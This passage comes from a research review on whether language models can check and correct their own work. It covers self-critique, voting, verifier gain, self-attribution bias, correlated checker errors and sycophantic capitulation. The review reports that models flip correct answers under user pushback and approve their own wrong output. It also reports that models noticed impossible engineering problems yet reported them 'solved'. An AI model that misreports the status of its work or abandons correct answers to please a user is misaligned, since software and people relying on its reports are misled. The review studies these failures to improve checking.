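Repairs helped much more when the model was given the location of the mistake. Even so, Tyen and colleagues point out that, at the rates measured on the object-tracking task, accuracy that started at 50% would rise to 68.6%, but accuracy that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The rates at which right answers became wrong are rough, because most tasks had only 45 right answers to begin with.

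Calling this error correction overstates what PaLM 2 did. It was told where the mistake was, which a real user wouldn't know, and restarted from the last correct step without a description of the mistake or any need to understand it. Tyen and colleagues also simulated less reliable ways of locating mistakes. For most tasks, restarting corrected more answers than it spoiled once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time, a higher rate than the 53% GPT-4 achieved.

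### Self-critique and a perfect checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, compared GPT-4's self-critique with checks by a program that never makes a mistake. They used 100 puzzles of each of four kinds. The Game of 24 involves combining four numbers to make 24. Graph coloring involves coloring a set of points so that no two linked points have the same color. Blocksworld involves finding a series of moves that stacks blocks in a given order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of puzzle described in unrelated words.

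For self-critique, GPT-4 judged its own solution and, if it found fault, tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in view, for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Vote over 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
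| Program says only that the answer is wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program checks up to 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |

Self-critique helped GPT-4 only in Blocksworld. When tested separately as a judge, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colorings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. It still judged 80% of all the Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly, because most were wrong and it rejected almost all of them. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

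GPT-4 did slightly worse at the Game of 24 after checking its own answers, even though a program can easily check whether the total is 24. Kamoi and colleagues had named the game as a task that should suit self-correction because its answers are easy to check.

Fresh attempts with no criticism did about as well as detailed feedback on most of the puzzles. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism matters much less than a reliable checker. Blocksworld is a big exception, where naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% for fresh attempts. Specific criticism therefore worked better on one puzzle out of four than a general statement that something was wrong, in a test where the criticism was always correct.

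### Voting with the same number of answers

A review uses extra prompts, and the model could use those prompts to answer the question again and vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 read and respond to one another's answers. These are the results on GSM8K, where a single answer was right 76.7% of the time:

| Number of answers | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
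| 3 | Not applicable | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

The debate did much better than a single answer, but a simple vote using the same amount of compute did better still. Much of the debate's benefit seems to come from having several answers to choose from. Compared with voting, a review that gains one point from three prompts is a poor use of them, at least on questions like these.

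Voting didn't help with the planning puzzles, where right answers were rare. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) explains that a vote works only if the model is already likely to give the right answer, which it often isn't on hard problems. Many of the puzzles also have several correct solutions, which can split the vote.

A vote also cannot produce an answer that none of the attempts contains. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a method that uses the results of checks to write new candidates and then chooses again. Across two models and eight benchmarks, it beat choosing from the original answers in nine of 16 comparisons, tied in four and lost in three. On programming problems where all five first attempts had failed, it found a correct solution 15.4% of the time with Gemma and 3.3% of the time with Qwen. Five more ordinary attempts might also have solved some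 of these problems, so the checks may not account for all of these successes.

### Verifier gain

A checker can also help without anyone revising anything. The solver keeps producing fresh answers until the checker accepts one. A false alarm then costs another attempt, and the solver may well find the right answer again. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure how much a checker adds in this arrangement:

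verifier gain = checker's precision − solver's accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver is right half the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 45 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so its precision is 69%, a verifier gain of 19 points over the solver's 50%. With a solver that is right 90% of the time, the same checker has a precision of 95% and a gain of only 5 points. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero, even though 90% of its verdicts on the stronger solver's answers would be correct.

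When some problems are much harder than others, verifier gain can overstate how much fresh attempts will improve accuracy. If a solver always gets the same half of the problems right and always gets the other half wrong, and the checker accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, the verifier gain is 33 points. But fresh attempts can't help, because the solver never solves the hard problems. When Lu and colleagues ran the real procedure for 144 pairs of solver and checker, with up to ten attempts per problem, pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more. The measure is therefore good for comparing checkers, but it doesn't necessarily predict how much accuracy will rise.

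They then applied it to 37 open models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least when they checked their own answers, slightly more when another model in the same family did, and most when a model from a different family did. More accurate solvers didn't gain more from checking themselves. They judged answers better overall but were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, which suggests that they miss the same errors when checking as when solving.

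Self-checking gave little benefit on any of the tasks. Checking by other models helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with factual questions. A model can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules, but confirming a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

### Checks that reasoning models already make

Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models gain little from another review because they already check their work while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Those older families also gained more from checking themselves. The explanation is plausible but not certain, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the families differ in many other ways.

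A check also has to change an answer to make it more accurate. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models do between first reaching a possible answer and finishing. Most of their further checks confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking might have been more useful.

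Checks inside reasoning may still be useful despite the 2% figure. When the first answer is already right, there is nothing to repair. The count also starts only once the model has an answer, so it leaves out earlier checks that caught a bad step. Still, the figure suggests that much of the checking after the first answer is repetition, and that a separate review by the same model would often be repetitive too.

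### Checking a made-up answer first

Wu and Yao reverse the usual order by having the model check an answer before it solves the problem. The prompt supplies an arbitrary answer, which is always "1" for mathematics and a random option for multiple-choice questions. The model therefore practices refuting an answer before it has one of its own, which it might defend when wrong or change when right.

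Their example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. If the model first tests a suggested price of $1 for the ball, it has to calculate that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3, not $1.10. It has then written down both conditions, which makes it more likely to apply them and reach the correct answer, 5 cents.

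Wu and Yao present it as a theorem that writing down conditions can't lower a model's chance of a right answer, because each condition rules out some wrong answers and no right ones. They assume that the model applies every condition it writes down, which it doesn't always do.

In tests on eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the method beat ordinary step-by-step prompting in every comparison:

| Test | Range of gains | Extra text |
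|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.5 to 12.8 points | 46% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 3.2 to 8.8 points | 37% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.0 to 4.6 points | 22% |

The extra text takes less computation than a second answer would, so voting isn't possible within the same compute budget. Suggesting "2025" instead of "1" made little difference, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a lucky guess. But the ordinary prompts led to shorter replies, so some of the gain may come from writing more. The gains were smaller on GPQA, which fits the idea that the method helps a model use the conditions in a question but can't supply missing knowledge.

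For programming, "1" isn't a meaningful suggestion, so the model first writes a program and then checks it in a new prompt that leaves out its earlier reasoning. Chain-of-verification hides the draft for a similar reason. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama 3.1 8B's first programs were right 81.1% of the time. Ordinary self-correction, with the earlier reasoning in view, raised this to 85.9%, and the new method raised it to 90.2%. Two independent attempts would have included at least one correct program only 84.8% of the time, so even always choosing the better one would not have matched the new method. On MBPP, another set of problems, the new method scored 61.5%, just below the 62.6% for getting at least one correct program in two attempts.

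The method also seemed to help reasoning models. Gemini 3 Pro reached 94.9% on GPQA's hardest set, with about 30% fewer errors than before. That set has only 198 questions, so the difference is about four answers and could be chance.

Checking a made-up answer can still cause a model, especially a smaller one, to miss a problem it would otherwise get right. In a problem about a house whose value rose by 150%, one model correctly rejected the made-up answer "1" but then calculated the new value as 150% of the purchase price, a mistake it didn't make with the ordinary prompt. For important questions, Wu and Yao suggest using both prompts and accepting an answer only if both produce it.

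## Does a model judge its own work too kindly or give in too easily?

A model that reviews its own answer can be sycophantic either by being too lenient and approving a wrong answer or by giving in and abandoning a right one.

A model that approves its own wrong answer may be judging its own work too leniently, or it may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. One way to distinguish these is to present the same error as someone else's and check whether the model is more likely to catch it.

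### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how a model responds to a wrong answer in the user's turn and in its own. Hidden markers label each turn of a conversation as the user's or the model's own. In one condition, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3", and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's turn and lets the model continue. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrects the user's arithmetic at some length, but when the same mistake is in its own turn, it stops without correcting it.

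A model that recovers from an error in the first condition but not in the second can't be short of knowledge. Tsui measures the gap like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, correctly solved 65.2% of school mathematics problems when the faulty working appeared in the user's message, but only 1.9% when it appeared in the model's own turn. This relative drop of 97% is the model's blind spot, which would be zero if the location of the faulty working made no difference.

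There were three sets of errors. The first contained trivial slips, the second contained school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and the third contained real mistakes from model-written solutions to harder problems. These are the average percentages of right final answers for 14 open models that don't reason before answering:

| Where the error was | Trivial slips | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
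|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| In the model's own turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| In the model's own turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but models differed widely. When their own turns contained trivial errors, Llama 4 Scout recovered 98% of the time and Qwen3-32B less than 1%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors.

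It is less clear whether this is leniency. When the error is in the model's own turn, nobody has asked for a review, so a model that stops there hasn't judged its answer at all. A wrong statement in a user's message invites a reply, and "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider. The experiment may therefore mainly show that these models don't start checking on their own. The gap could be much smaller when someone asks the model to review its work. Tsui acknowledges that the design always changes the error's author and its position in the conversation together.

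Every item also contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how many right answers "Wait" would turn into wrong ones. The number could be large. When Liu and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to find problems with its answers, some of which were right, its accuracy fell by almost 12 points.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn. They often write "Wait" themselves, as QwQ-32B did at the start of 77% of its continuations on the harder mathematics problems. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. At least half of the examples in the ordinary collections contained no word that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples in two large reasoning collections contained 30 and 170 such words.

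### Errors the models had made themselves

Tsui also tested three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on their own mistakes. The models had left all of these mistakes uncorrected, so their success rate in their own turn was zero by definition. When a user presented the same mistakes, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

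For these errors, leniency explains at least 4% to 11% of the failures, since the model could get the right answer once the error appeared to be someone else's. The other 89% to 96% remained no matter who seemed to have made the mistake, and the most natural explanation for most of them is that the model didn't know the right answer. When Tsui left out two sets of competition-level mathematics problems, the success rate on the remaining problems from that source rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%, as expected if difficulty was the main obstacle.

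The low figure may partly reflect cases where a model spotted the mistake but couldn't repair it, because Tsui counted a success only if the model reached the right final answer. The paper therefore calls the range a lower bound. Larger models might also recover from more of their own errors.

The 64.5% figure shows how much the location of an error matters when the model can usually fix it. The 4.3% to 10.8% range is closer to what a user needs to know, which is how many of a model's actual mistakes someone would expose by changing only who seemed to have made them. For small models working on hard questions, that change would expose few mistakes.

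### Starting a new session

If a model is lenient because it sees the work as its own, a reviewer in a fresh context should be stricter. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, all in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, one function for counting business days included Saturdays, and one script credited a technical standard to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

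The same model then reviewed each piece under four conditions. The F1 score in the last column combines precision and recall.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single review in the same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original instructions | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
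| Second review in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of Song's paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew much of that in the second version, after rechecking the records and finding that most of the descriptions from one run of the single self-review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Those descriptions might not have come from the model. Without that run, the fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004), but not clearly better than a single self-review (*p* = 0.26).

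Even the surviving result depends heavily on one run. The fresh session's F1 was 18.5 points higher than the second same-session review's in the first run, 2.5 points higher in the second run, and 0.2 points lower in the third. The fresh sessions also wrote their reviews in English, while the others wrote in Korean. This could have helped the fresh sessions if the model reasons better in English, or hurt them because the scoring program looked for words shared with Korean descriptions of the errors.

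The recall figures are evidence against leniency being the main obstacle. If the self-review missed errors mainly because it was lenient, a fresh session should have caught more of them. But the fresh session found no more of the planted errors than the single self-review did, and both missed more than 70%.

In all four conditions, at least about two thirds of the reported findings matched no planted error. Some of these were probably real faults the model introduced while writing, and the scoring program may have failed to match others to the planted errors they described, so the share of false alarms is unknown. The second same-session review had the lowest precision, which suggests that asking again in the same conversation mostly adds noise.

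Song also used fresh sessions to review the paper itself, which a model had helped to draft. The first session found 15 errors, including mismatched numbers. A later session found that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names, which the first had not flagged.

### Preferring its own version

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to rate the same output as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn than when a user presented it. Simply telling a model that it had written the output made little difference.

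In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

Models can show this preference without recognizing the work as their own. A model that favors long, cautious reports will write them and also score them highly. Hiding the author's name or starting a new session wouldn't prevent this, because the model would still apply the same standards. Whether or not it recognizes its own work, a model asked to pick the best of several drafts may choose a weaker one.

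### Noticing a fault and still reporting success

A model can also find the real fault in an answer and then approve it anyway. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, studied this with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and one made physically impossible by changing a number or assumption. The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be impossible, but every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

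One problem has a beam lying on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. Under the stated loads, the left end of the beam lifts by 3.49 millimeters. The impossible version states that a gauge measured that end moving 2.84 millimeters downward. Four models handled this in four different ways:

- GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved".
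- Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge as confirmation that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 built its whole calculation on the false reading.

Three recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model repaired the problem, answered the repaired version, and reported the original as solved. An engineer who read the full reply would see the warning, but software that read only the status would pass the result on. In five of the 11 replies, the repair appeared only in the prose and not in the part meant for software.

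Eight of the 12 failures came from the beam-on-a-bed problems, where ignoring a faulty gauge is fairly sensible. The models were arguably being helpful, but they still gave the wrong status, and what a checking procedure does next depends on that status.

Yang and Wang later retested four models, replacing the "cannot solve" option with one that let the models report "flawed", name the type of defect and give a reason. The prompt still didn't ask them to look for defects.

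| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" → "flawed" | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" → "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

"Cannot solve" may be a poor label for a flawed question, since it can imply that the model lacks the ability to solve it. The lack of a better option could therefore explain many of the failures. But when that option was added, three of the four models solved fewer of the valid problems, and there was no overall benefit for Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected most of the impossible ones. The results also varied between runs. With the original status options, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 problems in three earlier runs but only 12 in the retest.

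A second experiment tested whether the models were failing at the calculation. In Yang and Wang (2026), *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, each problem described a beam or spinning disk whose load or speed was a known percentage above or below the point of failure. Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 overloaded beams, some of them loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse. When asked separately for the limits of ten beams and disks, it calculated all ten accurately enough to tell a safe design from an impossible one.

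On a new set of designs, the researchers compared asking for a full answer with asking only whether the stated load or speed was possible. When asked only that question, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 valid ones. When asked for a full answer, it accepted 21 of the impossible designs. Ten of those 21 replies said that the load or speed exceeded the limit, and five more gave a limit below the stated value. Gemini 3.8 Flash also rejected every impossible beam when asked only about feasibility, including six that it had accepted in full answers.

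This is good evidence for asking about one specific fault at a time. Yes/no questions did slightly worse than open ones in chain-of-verification, but this one worked very well, probably because the models could calculate the answer instead of recalling it.

It is still unclear why the full answers were so much worse. Yang and Wang considered that a model might report "solved" to avoid discarding the valid parts of its answer. They predicted that Opus 5 would reject fewer impossible beams when the question asked for more quantities with valid answers. Instead, its rejections rose from 14 to 18 of 20. On the original beams, its rejections rose from 3 to 10 of 20 when the instructions were changed to require it to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value. Giving each quantity its own status raised them to 14, but this second change did not consistently help on new designs.

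Letting Opus 5 run Python code made no detectable difference either. In 22 of the 28 impossible designs it accepted when it could run code, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed, and an outside check can't help much if the final ruling doesn't reflect the result.

### Giving up right answers

Many researchers began studying how easily models give in soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered questions from seven tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and interpreting legal text. A simulated user then challenged each answer, whether or not it was right. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

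The most harmful wording cost the models about three times as much accuracy as the least harmful:

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 points |
| The user claims a PhD and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 points |
| The user's teacher said the answer is wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 points |
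| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 points |

Simply replying "I don't think so" did more damage than claiming to have a doctorate, which suggests that open disagreement mattered more than authority.

The models changed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Their accuracy still fell, because most of their first answers were right. GPT-4 started with 88% right answers and changed about 10% of those, compared with 30% of its wrong ones. Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, its accuracy would have fallen by almost 6 points; the actual drop was 6.4 points.

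Two small models from the Qwen and Llama families did much worse in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). When their first answer was right, pushback led them to switch to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When their first answer was wrong, the same pushback led them to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At those rates, pushback would help only a model whose first answers were right less than about a quarter of the time. The most harmful kind of pushback differed between the two models. Simple doubt harmed the Qwen model more than an appeal to emotion did, while the reverse was true for the Llama model.

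### What a change of answer can hide

Some of the answers a model changes after a user objects would have changed anyway. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) corrected for this by replaying each conversation with and without the objection, then subtracting the rate of changed answers without it from the rate with it. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers when asked again with no objection. The FlipFlop experiment had no such comparison, so it may overstate the effect of the challenges.

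They tested eleven recent models with about 760,000 replays. In one part, models judged whether the behavior in 240 short stories was wrong or acceptable. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the model's answer without stating one. The table shows how many percentage points each objection added to the rate of changed answers for four of the models:

| Model | The user states the opposite opinion | The user mildly disputes the answer |
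|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How much one kind of objection moved a model barely predicted how much the other kind would. The correlation between the two rankings of models was about zero, although different wordings of the same kind of objection gave similar rankings. This is surprising because there were only two possible verdicts. Disputing "wrong" implies that the behavior was acceptable, so both objections favor the same answer. Huang and Zhang caution that the objections also differed in how confident they sounded.

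The stories come with consensus labels, but Huang and Zhang don't treat those as the truth, so these results show how far verdicts moved, not whether they became less accurate. On arithmetic problems, which have definite right answers, one model reworked the problems under pressure and corrected itself, while another capitulated, abandoning correct answers without writing any new calculation. Counting how often each model changed its answers would not distinguish these two behaviors.

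Objections changed a model's answers far more often when it was already unsure. When its repeated judgments of a story were fairly evenly split, stating the opposite opinion changed its answer about 40 percentage points more often than when its judgments had always agreed. Uncertain answers most need checking, so a review is likely to focus on the answers where the model is easiest to sway.

A list of failure hypotheses is likely to include reasoned objections, which could be more persuasive than bare disagreement. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave models plausible arguments for wrong answers, some written by the same model and some by others. Models were more prone to abandon correct answers about moral disputes, security studies and law than about mathematics. In mathematics a model can redo the calculation, but in law it may have little besides its first answer to weigh against a well-written argument.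 Some models that were hard to sway still wrote strong arguments for wrong answers, so a model that resists persuasion can still mislead a weaker model when checking its work.

### Why one model can do both

A model can be too lenient with its own work and give in too easily for the same reason, because it doesn't work the problem out again. Its judgment then depends on other features of the conversation, so it may build on a wrong answer it has already given or yield to a user's objection. Tsui points out that the people who write and rate training examples prefer polished answers with no visible mistakes, so those examples rarely include corrections. The ratings probably also encourage models to agree with users.

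Tsui compared Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity when an error was in its own turn with its activity when the error was in the user's message. Shifting the activity towards the user-message pattern helped the model recover from errors in its own turn on 31.4% of school mathematics problems, up from 1.9%. A random shift of the same size raised the rate only to 2.8%. Adding "Wait" also helped the model recover, though it hardly moved the activity in that direction. These results suggest that recovery depends on who seems to have written the answer and, largely separately, on whether the text includes a cue to check it again.

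A model is more likely to judge its own work too kindly when the answer is in its own turn and nothing prompts a check. When a user objects, especially by saying outright that the answer is wrong, giving in too easily becomes the bigger risk. Asking a neutral question about one fault in a fresh context should reduce both problems, because the model has no earlier answer to continue from and no objection to give in to. A fresh context doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks, though, and neither does handing the work to a different model with the same gaps.

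The verdicts a model can choose from also affect its answer, as they did in the engineering problems when "flawed" replaced "cannot solve". The word used for a verdict can matter too. When Huang and Zhang asked for yes/no answers, pressure pushed models towards "no", whichever verdict "no" stood for.

Resistance to pressure is therefore poor evidence of careful self-review. Opus 5 didn't change its judgments under pressure on the moral stories, even where those judgments had varied, but it failed to reject 18 of 30 impossible problems in the engineering retest. Mild disputes shifted Haiku 4.5's judgments more than those of most other models, and it failed to reject 28 of the 30 problems. Developers can reduce either failure through training, but reducing one doesn't guarantee reducing the other.

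Writing out reasons can also make a model harder to sway, whether or not the reasons are good. Huang and Zhang replaced some models' bare verdicts with verdicts that included a rationale. Among the five models that a stated opinion had noticeably swayed, this reduced the opinion's effect by about 6 points. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, produced much of the same reduction. In arithmetic, a written derivation could protect a wrong answer as well as a right one. A solver whose draft includes a long account of the checks it has passed may therefore be slower to accept a valid objection, even if those checks were worthless.

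## Do a model and its checker miss the same errors?

Even a checker that works in a fresh context, judges strictly and resists bad objections can approve a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the solver. Such shared mistakes can enter a checking procedure in two places.

The checker may fail to list the fault. If a solver misses the case where a median function adds two enormous numbers, a checker with similar training may miss it too. Every hypothesis on the list then passes, and nothing shows that one is missing. People given an incomplete fault tree likewise hardly noticed the gaps. Or the checker may list the right fault but get the check wrong. Cohen and colleagues' examiner produced the right question, how many corners an octahedron has, but the examinee repeated its wrong answer of eight.

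### The right input with the wrong expected output

A software test consists of an input and an expected output, and a poor choice of either can let a faulty program pass. A model may choose only inputs on which the program works. Or it may choose an input that triggers the bug but write down the program's wrong output as the expected one.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for three sets of programming problems and kept the programs that gave wrong outputs but failed no more than half of the reference tests. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new session from the task description alone.

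When models could see the code, chain-of-verification prompts led every model to write more tests than any other method did, but those tests still caught 13.4 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

The tests written from the description caught the most faults, even though they often included the fewest inputs on which the faulty program and a correct one behaved differently. The most natural explanation is that the models that saw the code often tested the right inputs but expected the wrong outputs, though Konstantinou and colleagues didn't grade the expected outputs directly. Even with the code hidden, the tests missed three quarters of the faults. Some were hard to find because the researchers had picked the subtlest faulty program for each problem, but a model can also misread a task the same way twice.

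### Making the same mistake twice

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often six small open models repeated their own errors on questions about medical images. When a model got a question wrong, the researchers asked it again in a fresh context that didn't include its first answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it.

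The models also judged one another's wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. Even after the researchers adjusted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how convincing the solvers' errors were, the odds that a checker approved a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

A narrower check helped. In the researchers' method, the model first answers the question again without seeing its original answer, then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either answer, and the last step is to decide which answer the observation supports. Averaged over the models and five sets of questions, this reduced the share of wrong answers that checkers approved from 73% to 40%. It also reduced the share of right answers they approved from about 84%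 to 62%, calculated from the reported averages. That was a reasonable trade for these models, which were right only about 41% of the time, but would be a poor one for a model that is usually right.

### The rate at which both accept a false claim

Suppose two models judge the same set of false claims, and one accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the other a share *p*₂. If their errors were independent, the share accepted by both would be *p*₁*p*₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out this share when the errors are correlated.

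Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the other model. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so its average is the joint error rate, *J*. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is *J* − *p*₁*p*₂. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives:

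*J* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims. The product of the error rates is 0.5%, and the product of the square roots is about 0.065. Each extra 0.1 of correlation therefore adds about 0.65 percentage points to the joint error rate. The last column below shows the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing, which is 1 − *J* ÷ 5%.

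| Correlation of errors | Both accept the false claim | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% | 0% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but a second opinion could help a great deal or not at all. Someone who knows only the two error rates can't tell which row applies.

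### Measuring shared errors across families

Gorbett and colleagues took the correlations 0.26 and 0.36 from real models. They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims, ranging from simple comparisons of numbers to popular misconceptions. Besides using the models' yes/no answers, they trained two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activity for true claims and for false ones, and the other kind uses logistic regression.

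| Probe | Correlation, same family → different families | Both accept a false claim, same family → different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 → 0.26 | 9.8% → 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 → 0.35 | 8.4% → 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both were wrong. One reason is that the probes' error rates were around 20%, so many errors would have coincided even without correlation. Another is that two families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, the joint error rate with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs.

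Joint error rates ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, a far wider spread than between families. On average, the second model exposed only about 40% of the better one's errors. Using mass-mean probes to read the models' internal activity, instead of relying on their yes/no answers, reduced joint errors from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the yes/no answers.

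These models judged fixed claims rather than one another's answers. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another has written.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Someone who doesn't know the right answers can still detect some shared errors by asking two models about pairs of claims where exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If the models each accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs for which this happens is called the consistency floor because the true rate of shared errors can't be lower.

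Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they also both accept the true claim. The consistency floor is 6%, and the actual rate of shared errors is 10%.

In the other four pairs, both models might accept "larger" and reject "smaller". Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip. The models would give the same answers if 61 really were larger, so analyzing those answers further can't reveal the error. The test is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves, because nearly all of their shared errors are flips. It also fails if someone mistakenly writes a pair in which both claims are true.

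Models that tend to say "yes" contradict themselves often, which makes the test look better than it is. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' yes/no answers, depending on the set of claims. For a typical pair of models on the three hardest sets they tested this way, 8% to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% false.

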